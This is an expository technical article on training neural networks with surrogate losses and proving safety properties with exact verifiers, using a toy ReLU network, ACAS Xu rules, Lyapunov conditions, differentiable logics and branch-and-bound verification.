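# Training neural networks with surrogate losses and exact verification of safety properties

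## Safety properties, training losses and verifiers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training program runs the network on example inputs, computes a number that measures how bad the outputs are (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. People then judge the trained network by running it on further examples. This is enough for many purposes, but the designer of a network that steers an aircraft or a robot may want to know that no input in a whole region, including inputs nobody has tested, produces a dangerous output. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove such statements. Much recent work combines it with training to produce networks whose safety can be proved.

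Testing cannot prove that a network satisfies a safety property, because the input space is effectively infinite and any test set leaves gaps (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). Engineers tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that even this many trials cannot rule out faults in a network that replaces the system, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between two tested points.

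### Networks made of flat pieces

Most verification work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t): a positive number passes through unchanged (the unit is active) and a negative number becomes zero (the unit is inactive). Each layer of the network takes the vector z from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies the ReLU to every entry:

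z_new = ReLU(W·z + b)

If we fix which units are active, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Another pattern of active and inactive units gives another linear function, valid on another part of the input space. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its graph consists of flat facets joined at their edges. Finding the largest output on one facet is easy, but there may be too many facets to check, since n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these patterns never occur, but nobody knows in advance which.

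The smallest useful example has one input, two hidden units and one adjustable weight w:

f(x) = w·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

When x is positive, only the left-hand unit is active and the output is wx. When x is negative, only the other unit is active and the output is −wx. So f(x) = w|x|, a V with two straight pieces. (With a minus sign between the two units and w = 1, the output equals the input, which is the toy network that Katz and colleagues use.) Suppose the inputs range over [−1, 1] and the output must never exceed 1.5.

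That requirement is a safety property. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give, a property names a region X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and states:

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y

Here X is [−1, 1] and Y is the set of all numbers up to 1.5. For positive w, the largest output is w, at the two ends of the interval, so the property holds exactly when w is at most 1.5. A network with w = 2 would pass a test at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, where its output never exceeds 1, but it would violate the property at x = 0.9, where its output is 1.8. An input in X whose output is outside Y is called a counterexample.

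### Robustness, advisory rules and decrease conditions

Three kinds of property recur, and this year's contest for verification tools still used all of them as benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The most common safety property is local robustness. An image classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For an image x₀ with correct class c and a radius ε, the region X contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, and the set Y contains every list of scores in which c has the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a common radius is 2/255, or two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Each proof covers only the region around one image, so researchers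 report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which robustness has been proved. One of the CIFAR-10 networks used in the 2026 benchmarks has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255.

Advisory rules come from engineering knowledge and do not centre on any data point. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table. *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, by Kheterpal and Jeannin, reports that this table ranks five actions over 120 million states. The table takes more than two gigabytes, too much for small aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two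 angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote down says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing. In numbers, X is the set of situations in which

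- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the other aircraft lies within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from one's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly opposite;
- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other's at least 960.

Y is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which they applied it. A second rule requires the network to advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Their program found an input on which the network did neither.

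The last sort concerns a system that moves. Let x be the state of, say, a small drone (its position, tilt and speeds). A controller network reads x and chooses an action, and the system passes to a next state g(x). The designer wants the drone to settle at a resting point. The classical tool is a Lyapunov function: a function V of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every path, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the decrease condition as

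V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some small κ > 0

A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it is sure to reach the resting point. V rarely decreases everywhere, so Li and colleagues require it to decrease only where it is below some level ρ. The property is then that, for every x in a box B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases as required and g(x) is still in B. If this holds, every x in B with V(x) < ρ is in the region of attraction.

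A barrier function h serves a related purpose when the aim is to keep a system out of unsafe states rather than to make it settle. It is zero or positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and the designer shows that no path leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. For a continuous-time system, a sufficient condition is that h changes at a rate of at least −α·h(x) for some α > 0, so h cannot fall any further once it reaches zero. With both kinds of function, the verifier checks only a condition on the present state and the next moment, and a theorem of control theory extends the result to all later times.

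These conditions involve a controller, a model of the drone and the function V. One can chain the three into a larger network whose output is V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)·V(x). The conditions then take the form "f(x) lies in Y", which an ordinary verifier can examine. The 2026 competition had 80 questions of this type about a simulated quadrotor and 12 about safety certificates for other control tasks.

### The ideal training problem

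All of these properties reduce to the sign of one number. Write v(θ, x) for the violation at input x when the network has weights θ: positive if the output is forbidden, negative if it is allowed with room to spare. In the small example v is w|x| − 1.5. For robustness it is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. For the rule about oncoming aircraft it is the lowest of the other four scores minus the score of "clear of conflict". Leaving ties aside, the property holds exactly when the largest violation over X is not positive, and so the ideal way to train for it would be to solve

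minimise over θ the maximum over x in X of v(θ, x)

The inner maximisation finds the input with the largest v for the current weights, and the outer minimisation looks for weights that make this largest v as small as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put this min-max form at the centre of research on robust classifiers. It replaces v with the ordinary classification loss, and training minimises the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss near each example, averaged over the examples. A classifier that keeps this loss low is accurate as well as robust. Minimising the violation alone does not reward accuracy. In the small example, w = 0 gives the best possible value, −1.5, but the network then always outputs zero. In such cases one adds the violation as a penalty to a loss on the data.

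Suppose the training data in the example lie on the curve 1.2|x|. The squared error is then smallest at w = 1.2, which is 0.3 below the limit, so fitting the data does not conflict with safety and a perfect method would return 1.2. A real method has to estimate the maximum, and an estimate that is too high can push w below 1.2 and worsen the fit to the data.

Training relies on estimates of the maximum because computing it exactly at every step would take too long. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. A clause such as "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these expressions, and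 it can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A method that always found the maximum output quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Exact verification is also slow in practice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about four and a half days of computing to check one ACAS Xu rule on 41 networks, and their program ran out of time on four more. Tools have improved enormously since then, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu question. But networks have also grown. Ladner and colleagues report that the top-ranked verifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per question, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers undecided. Using exact verification during training would require new answers for a whole batch of examples at each of many thousands of weight updates.

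Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot train a network on the pass-or-fail verdict alone. It adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In the example, the verdict is "pass" for every w up to 1.5 and "fail" for every w above that. At w = 2, the verdict stays "fail" when w changes slightly, so the slope is zero and gradient descent has no direction in which to move w.

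Training minimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that replaces the verifier's verdict. The loss may come from an attack, which is a gradient search for a bad input, or from a guaranteed bound on the outputs. The attack gives a value at or below the true worst-case loss, and the bound gives a value at or above it (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Penalising violations at randomly drawn inputs is simpler than either, but Li and colleagues reject it for control problems, where the condition must hold at every point and even a few errors on a test set are too many.

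### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a fixed network, a region X and a set Y, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. It returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class with a proof or a counterexample. A complete verifier can still leave a question open if it reaches its time limit.

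Safety depends on soundness, which even sophisticated sampling does not provide. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for a network's extreme outputs and returns "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's own description calls these answers unsound. Many sound verifiers instead compute a range that is certain to contain every output but may be too wide, so they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

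A counterexample is also easier to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input. When two tools in the competition disagree, the organisers therefore ask for the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. They award 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, 0 for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

### Train, check, use the result, stop

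Methods that combine a surrogate loss with a separate check mostly follow the same cycle. The designer trains the network for a while to lower the surrogate loss, then freezes the weights and runs the verifier. If the verifier proves the property, the cycle ends. The guarantee covers only those exact weights, so any further training voids it.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the designer can add it to the training data or strengthen the penalty, then train again. Kheterpal and Jeannin warn that retraining may not remove the old counterexample and may introduce new ones, so the verifier has to repeat the whole check. If the answer is "unknown", the designer can allow more time, cut the region into smaller parts, or change the training so that the next network is easier to analyse. In the small example, training might start at w = 2 and stop too early, at w = 1.6. The verifier returns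 x = 1, where the output is 1.6. The designer adds this input to the data with its correct output of 1.2 and resumes training. The next round ends at w = 1.3, and the verifier proves the property.

The surrogate loss needs no guarantee because the proof depends only on the final weights. A crude surrogate can waste time or reduce accuracy, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept an unsafe network. The cycle of training and checking can also end without a proof if the designer runs out of time. For image classifiers, researchers commonly run the complete check once, after training, and publish the resulting certified accuracy.

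## How the training loss differs from what the verifier measures

A network can violate its safety property even when its surrogate loss is zero, and it can satisfy the property when the loss is well above zero. This mismatch has several causes with different remedies, so when a check fails, it matters which cause is responsible.

### Averages over samples

A safety property covers every input in the region X, but the simplest training loss averages over a finite list of inputs. With v(θ, x) for the violation at input x, as before, and samples x₁, …, x_N, the loss is

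L_sample(θ) = (1/N) · Σ max(0, v(θ, xᵢ))

Samples on which the network is safe add nothing to the training loss. In the running example, the violation is w|x| − 1.5. If w is 2 and the samples are x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the output is 1.0 at both, so the sampled loss is zero. But the true maximum output is 2, above the limit of 1.5, and occurs at the two ends of the interval. With these samples, the loss and its slope are both zero for any w below 3, so this penalty does not push w down during training.

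More samples help, but they help less as violations become rarer. If samples are drawn uniformly at random from [−1, 1], a quarter of them are violations when w = 2. At w = 1.51 the network is still unsafe, but only where |x| is above 0.993, and a hundred random samples miss that region about half the time. The problem gets much worse with more inputs. If a network with ten inputs is unsafe only when every input lies in the outer quarter of its range, about one random sample in a million is a violation. Averaging also dilutes the violations that are sampled. One violation of 0.5 among 1,000 samples raises the loss by 0.0005.

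Some researchers knowingly train on a loss that differs from the property they verify. In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) train a network to approximate the equations of a dynamical system, and require the error to stay below a fixed limit at every state in a region. They would like to minimise the maximum error but reject that loss as non-differentiable. Instead, they minimise the mean error over sampled states, then use a solver for logical formulas to check that the maximum error is below the limit.

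Sampling can also hide a violation even when the method computes a worst-case loss for each sample. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, train networks that sit inside ordinary programs with "if" statements. Their method randomly samples routes through the program, computes a worst-case loss for each, and averages the results. They warn that it will probably miss an unsafe route whose probability is close to zero, and the loss will then be too low.

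### A verdict with no slope

Write M(θ) for the largest violation over all of X. The verifier's verdict, as a function of the weights, is

verdict(θ) = 1 (fail) if M(θ) > 0, and 0 (pass) otherwise

The verifier's yes-or-no verdict has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) find it unreasonable that two nearly identical networks should receive opposite verdicts, and they want to rebuild verification on a logic with degrees of truth. A designer deciding whether to install a network still needs a yes or a no, so the objection seems stronger for training than for the final check.

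The usual fix is to replace the step with a ramp, max(0, M(θ)), which is zero for exactly the same weights as the verdict. In the example, it has slope 1 once w exceeds 1.5. But a ramp does not help if M itself jumps. Yang and Chaudhuri give a small program in which a network reads x between −5 and 5 and outputs y. The program returns x + 10 if y is at most 1 and x − 5 otherwise, and the result must not exceed 1. The first branch is always unsafe and the second is always safe, so when a small change of weights lifts the last few values of y above 1, the largest violation jumps from at least 4 to −1 or less. The gradient does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent cannot use it to find the safe weights. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore weight each branch by the estimated probability that the program enters it, which gives gradient descent a way to make the unsafe branch rarer.

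Edwards and colleagues had the same problem inside the network, because one of their designs uses units that output only 0 or 1. They trained that design with a particle swarm instead of gradient descent. A particle swarm moves a population of candidate weights around and compares their losses, so it doesn't need gradients, but it converges more slowly and works less well on large networks.

### Below and above the worst case

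A ramp still requires the value of M(θ), and training can only estimate it. An attack returns one input x_adv in X. A verifier's bound is a number B(θ) that is certain to be at least as large as the violation at every input in X. This gives a chain of three losses:

max(0, v(θ, x_adv)) ≤ max(0, M(θ)) ≤ max(0, B(θ))

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

The left inequality holds because M is a maximum over inputs that include x_adv, and the right one holds because B is at least as large as every violation.

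The worst-case loss is zero exactly when the property holds. The bound loss is never smaller than the worst-case loss, so a bound loss of zero proves the property. An attack loss of zero shows only that this particular search found no counterexample. A positive attack loss disproves the property because it comes with a counterexample, while a positive bound loss may mean only that the bound is loose.

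In the running example at w = 2, an attack that starts from x = 0.5 reaches x = 1 and gives the correct loss of 0.5. An attack that starts from x = 0 stays there because software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to zero at that point, so its loss is zero. At w = 1.2 the property holds, but a crude bound that lets both hidden units reach 1 at once allows an output of up to 2.4, so the bound loss is 0.9.

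Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This loss is never exactly zero, but a low enough upper bound on it still proves the property, as Kaulen and colleagues set out. If the bound for one image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability throughout the region, so no other class can overtake it. An average bound below 0.69 over many images does not prove this for any particular image.

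The training loss can differ greatly from the verifier's result even when the network is safe. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divided the state space of a simulated quadrotor into about 20 million boxes and trained on a bound for each. At the end of training, the bounds failed to prove the property on 6% of the boxes, or more than a million. A complete verifier then divided these boxes further and proved the property on all of them.

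### Turning a formula into a number

The formulas above take the violation v as given. Defining v is easy for a single inequality, but many rules have several clauses. The ACAS Xu rule that requires either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" is an "or" between two claims, and each claim is an "and" of several inequalities between scores. A differentiable logic turns any such formula into a function with gradients, one connective at a time.

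DL2 (Fischer et al., 2019) assigns each formula a nonnegative loss. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b). "And" becomes a sum, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "or" becomes a product, which is zero if either part is zero. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true at the given input. For the requirement f(x) ≤ 1.5, DL2 gives the penalty max(0, f(x) − 1.5) used above.

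Fuzzy logics are much older, and they give each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which training has to raise. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on signals that change over time. Its robustness value is a margin, positive for a satisfied formula and negative for a violated one, so a ≤ b becomes b − a. The table gives the arithmetic. DL2 originally had no "implies", so the table uses an extension from *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026).

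| Logic | True when | A and B | A or B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | loss is 0 | A + B | A · B | max(B − A, 0) |
| Gödel | value is 1 | min(A, B) | max(A, B) | 1 if A ≤ B, else B |
| Łukasiewicz | value is 1 | max(A + B − 1, 0) | min(A + B, 1) | min(1 − A + B, 1) |
| Product | value is 1 | A · B | A + B − A · B | 1 if A ≤ B, else B/A |
| STL, exact form | margin is positive | min(A, B) | max(A, B) | max(−A, B) |

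Training often doesn't need an implication in the loss. If the premise only restricts the inputs, it can define the region X, and only the conclusion has to be translated into a loss. When an implication remains, its loss can disagree with ordinary logic. An implication with a false premise is true, but its DL2 loss is still positive if the conclusion is further from true than the premise.

A translation is sound if it gives the value for "true" only where the formula is true. Soundness applies to one input at a time, so a result of "true" at one input doesn't show that the formula holds in the rest of the region. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) uses Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to establish which of six logics are sound. The Gödel and product logics are sound, and so are DL2 and STL if the formula contains no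 "not". Łukasiewicz logic is unsound, as is the Yager family, which generalises it.

The failure is easy to reproduce with the false statement 3 ≤ 1, which has the value 0.5 in their scheme. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds values, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" has the value 1, which means fully true. STL has trouble with "not" when the margin is zero. The statement 3 = 3 has margin 0, which has to count as true, but its negation has margin −0, which equals 0 and so also counts as true. The team had earlier tried to prove by hand that Yager logic was sound, by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, and the program exposed the mistake.

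A sound loss can still be hard to train with. If "and" is a minimum or a maximum, only the worst clause receives any gradient, and improving the others does not change the loss. The Łukasiewicz "and" is worse because it gives no gradient at all when a formula is badly violated. For two clauses with values of 0.4, for example, it equals zero and is flat. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who adapted STL for training in 2020, therefore required that improving any one clause should improve the whole, a property they called shadow-lifting. They also proved that no "and" can have this property while being both associative (the grouping of clauses does not matter) and idempotent ("A and A" equals A). DL2's "and" is not idempotent, so writing a clause twice doubles its weight. Varnai and Dimarogonas's version of STL replaces the minimum with a smooth weighted average, which is not associative. A parameter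 moves this average towards the exact minimum, and in the limit it loses shadow-lifting.

Capucci and colleagues object that DL2's guarantee is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. That is a fair criticism for an average over a large data set, but the loss for a single inequality does reach zero, as it did in the running example. The more serious problem is that the slope of the loss also becomes zero at that point.

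### Comparing the logics by what a verifier can prove

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested how much this matters. They also put forward a logic of their own, QLL, whose losses run from minus to plus infinity, with zero or less counting as satisfied. Its connectives are smooth versions of the maximum and minimum:

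A and B = (1/p) · log(e^(pA) + e^(pB))

A or B = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB))

With p = 5 and clause losses of 0.5 and 0.3, QLL's "and" gives 73% of the gradient to the worse clause and 27% to the other. The soundness theorem for QLL covers only the limit of infinite p. At p = 5, an "or" between two claims that are each violated by 0.1 has a loss of about −0.04, which wrongly counts as satisfied. The "and" errs in the safe direction, since its loss is never below the larger of the two clause losses.

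The team trained small image classifiers with each logic. During training, an attack searched for the worst image near each example, and training lowered the logical loss on that image along with the classification loss. Afterwards, the complete verifier Marabou had 30 seconds per image to prove the property. The table shows robustness at radius 0.2 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, averaged over five runs. The attack in the third column used each network's training loss, except on the ordinary network, where it used the QLL loss.

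| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Attack found nothing | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with product logic satisfied the property on 95.3% of randomly drawn inputs and withstood an attack using the product loss on 94.3% of images, but Marabou proved none of them robust. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with QLL's loss, they withstood it on only 0.3% of images, so they were never close to robust. The product loss is flat wherever the property holds, so an attack that starts from a correctly classified image has no gradient to follow, and training relied on this same attack.

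A simpler requirement, with no "and" or "or", isolates this effect: the score of the correct class must be at least 0.7 throughout the region. DL2 turns it into max(0.7 − score, 0), which stays at zero once the requirement is met, whereas STL and QLL turn it into 0.7 − score, which keeps falling. On every image, each network withstood the attack that used its own training loss. Marabou proved the requirement for 24.2% of digits after training with DL2, and for 93.4% after training with either of the others. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the threshold was 0.6, and the shares were 15.2% with DL2 and 99.0% with either of the others.

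The case for QLL over STL is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The two tie on the 0.7 requirement because their losses are identical there. Their best settings reached 82.9% and 82.4% on the rule that a classifier of dice photographs must never report two opposite faces. QLL's 46% on digits has a standard deviation of 23 points over the five runs, and the researchers call the experiments purely demonstrative. It seems safe to conclude that a training loss should not go flat once the property holds, but it is much less certain which smooth connectives are best.

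*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) ranks translating a property into a loss as the weakest form of training for that property, and notes that training on guaranteed bounds gives more assurance but usually handles fewer kinds of property. A designer can also combine the two by translating a formula into a loss and then bounding that loss over a whole region, as Shi and colleagues do for their controllers.

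### Losses that a useless network satisfies

A network can also be proved to have zero loss over the whole region and still not behave as the designer wanted. For example, adding 1,000 to all ten scores satisfies the 0.7 requirement everywhere near any reasonable image without changing any classification, so proving the requirement does not show that the predicted class is stable. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement does not prevent the label from changing.

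Control problems have a less obvious version of this. With x′ for the state that follows x, Shi and colleagues turn the Lyapunov condition (V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V decreases and x′ stays in the box) into one number:

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + D(x′) }

Here D(x′) adds up how far x′ lies outside the box in each direction. A minimum replaces the "or" and a sum replaces the "and", and the condition holds exactly when g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the box. But training can achieve this without improving the controller, by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which shrinks the region of attraction to a tiny area around the resting point. The verifier would correctly pass such a controller, because the property does hold in that area.

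To prevent this, Shi and colleagues draw random states x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ from the box at each step and measure what share of them have V below ρ. While that share is under a chosen target, they add the term

L_extra = (λ/n) · Σ max(0, V(x̃ᵢ) − ρ + ε)

where λ sets the weight of the term and ε is a small margin. The term pulls V down at the sampled states and so enlarges the region. An earlier method needed a list of states that ought to be inside, which its designers chose with the help of a classical linear controller. The new term is an average over samples, with all the weaknesses of one, but here that does little harm. It affects only how large the region becomes, and the verifier still checks the condition on every state in the box.

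In the running example, the squared error on the data serves this purpose by keeping w away from 0. Yang and Chaudhuri make the same arrangement explicit by minimising the loss on the data subject to a worst-case safety loss of zero. They adjust the weight of the safety loss during training.

Even with such a term, the proved region can be small. For the hardest quadrotor task, in which the controller must estimate part of the eight-dimensional state, Shi and colleagues' figures imply that the region of attraction fills about 0.1% of the box. Volume exaggerates how small the region is in eight dimensions, since a box with sides 43% as long would have the same volume. Still, a report that such a controller "passed" means little without the size of the region.

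## How an exact verifier decides a property

A complete verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property by ruling out every part of the search space that could contain one. If it runs out of time first, the property is neither proved nor disproved. Verifiers differ mainly in how they divide the search space and how early they can discard a part of it.

### The search as a list of constraints

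In the running example, write p for the output of the left-hand hidden unit and q for the output of the other. A counterexample is then a set of numbers x, p and q that satisfies

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x)
- w·(p + q) > 1.5

Without the ReLUs, all the constraints would be linear, and linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, would find a solution or show that none exists. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) fits more complicated properties into the same scheme by turning any mixture of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities into a few extra layers at the end of the network. The verifier then only has to check whether a single output can have the wrong sign.

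The ReLUs make the problem NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved by translating logical satisfiability problems into networks. The translation must handle inputs that are fractions. With a = b = c = 1/3, the expression for the clause "a or b or c" equals 1, its value for a true clause, although none of the three is true. To keep every input x close to 0 or 1, the appendix of the Reluplex paper requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint fails because it allows x = 0.5, where the sum is 0. The theorem still holds, because one can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0, which on [0, 1] happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

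NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many large problems can still be solved. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Each network has a second output that rejects fractional inputs. Four tools solved all 100 correctly.

### Case splitting with Reluplex and Marabou

The simplest complete method tries every pattern of active and inactive units and solves one linear problem for each. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017, delays splitting into these cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex algorithm, which keeps a current value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex stores each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the activation function would give for that input.

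Suppose w = 2 and we ask for an output of at least 1.6. Reluplex might proceed as follows:

1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too low. Reluplex raises it to 1.6, which requires p + q = 0.8, and sets p = 0.8.
2. The left-hand unit now has input 0 and output 0.8, which no ReLU would produce. Reluplex raises its input to 0.8.
3. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.8 and the other unit's input becomes −0.8. Its output is 0, as it should be.

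Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.8 is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without splitting into cases.

If w = 1.2 and we ask for an output above 1.5, no repair can succeed, and the program keeps returning to the same units. After five repairs to one ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit active and one with it inactive. If the left-hand unit is active, x is at least 0, the other unit outputs 0, and the network's output is 1.2x. If the left-hand unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and the output is −1.2x. The output is at most 1.2 in both cases, so linear programming finds no solution in either, which proves the property. One split fixed the state of both units here. In large networks, Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed the state of all the others.

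Reluplex also uses contradictions to shorten its search. If it has made eight nested guesses and the fifth caused a contradiction, it can undo the last three at once instead of exploring them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, extends this idea considerably with techniques from modern logic solvers.

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could hardly handle such networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight easy verification problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit on each problem. The logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each.

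Proving the real rules was much harder. The rule that took four and a half days requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it took 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, still a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns per network. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, out of 300 ReLUs. Reluplex ran out of time on another rule, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

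Katz and a larger team published a successor, Marabou, in 2019. It extends the approach to other piecewise linear functions. Flinkow and colleagues used it to compare differentiable logics. Marabou was not entered in the 2026 competition.

### One binary variable for each ReLU

Instead of writing a special solver, one can describe each ReLU with a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to an existing optimiser. Suppose we already know that a unit's input t lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let z be its output, and let δ be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues take from Tjeng and Tedrake requires

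- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ t
- z ≤ u·δ
- z ≤ t − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the condition z ≤ u·δ forces z to be 0, and z ≥ t then means the input t is at most 0, so the unit is inactive. If δ = 1, the last condition becomes z ≤ t. Combined with z ≥ t, this gives z = t, so the unit is active. The network is now a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Researchers have spent decades developing solvers for such problems.

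Such a solver usually starts by relaxing the problem and letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ then gives

z ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l)

This is a straight line above the ReLU, and together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ t it encloses a triangle. In the running example, the input of each unit lies between −1 and 1, so p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2, which gives p + q ≤ 1. The relaxed problem therefore bounds the output by w, the true maximum, before the solver fixes any δ.

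This works only if l and u are tight. If we knew only that the inputs lay between −2 and 2, the same formula would give p + q ≤ 2 and a bound of 2w. The encoding, as well as the method, may therefore have contributed to Gurobi's poor result in 2017. In that test, Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise. Mixed-integer solving is still useful as a component. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, applies it to smaller networks after computing tight bounds by other means.

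### Branch and bound

Most of the best current verifiers use branch and bound. In terms of the violation v, which is positive for a forbidden output, the procedure is:

1. Take one part of the input region from a list of open parts. At the start, the list contains only the whole region.
2. Compute an upper bound on v over that part. If the bound is zero or less, discard the part, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
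3. Otherwise, search the part for an input with positive v. If there is one, stop and return it.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the part and put the pieces on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. A search that misses a counterexample cannot make the verifier wrongly conclude that the property holds, because the verifier discards a part only when a bound proves the property on that part.

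The simplest kind of bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. For w = 1.2 on [−1, 1], IBP gives the crude bound from earlier, 2w = 2.4, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. The bound is this high because the intervals allow both hidden units to output 1 for the same x.

The verifier then splits the input interval at x = 0. On [0, 1], the left-hand unit still ranges from 0 to 1, but the other always outputs 0, so the bound falls from 2w to w, the true maximum. The same happens on [−1, 0] with the units exchanged. Since w = 1.2 is below 1.5, the verifier discards both halves and reports a proof. If w were 2, both halves would keep a bound of 2, and the search in step 3 would find a counterexample such as x = 1.

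A badly placed split slows the proof but does not affect correctness. If the verifier splits at x = 0.5, the piece [0.5, 1] passes with a bound of 1.2, but the bound on [−1, 0.5] is 1.5w = 1.8. Splitting that piece at its midpoint, −0.25, gives bounds of 1.2 and 0.9, so the proof takes two splits instead of one.

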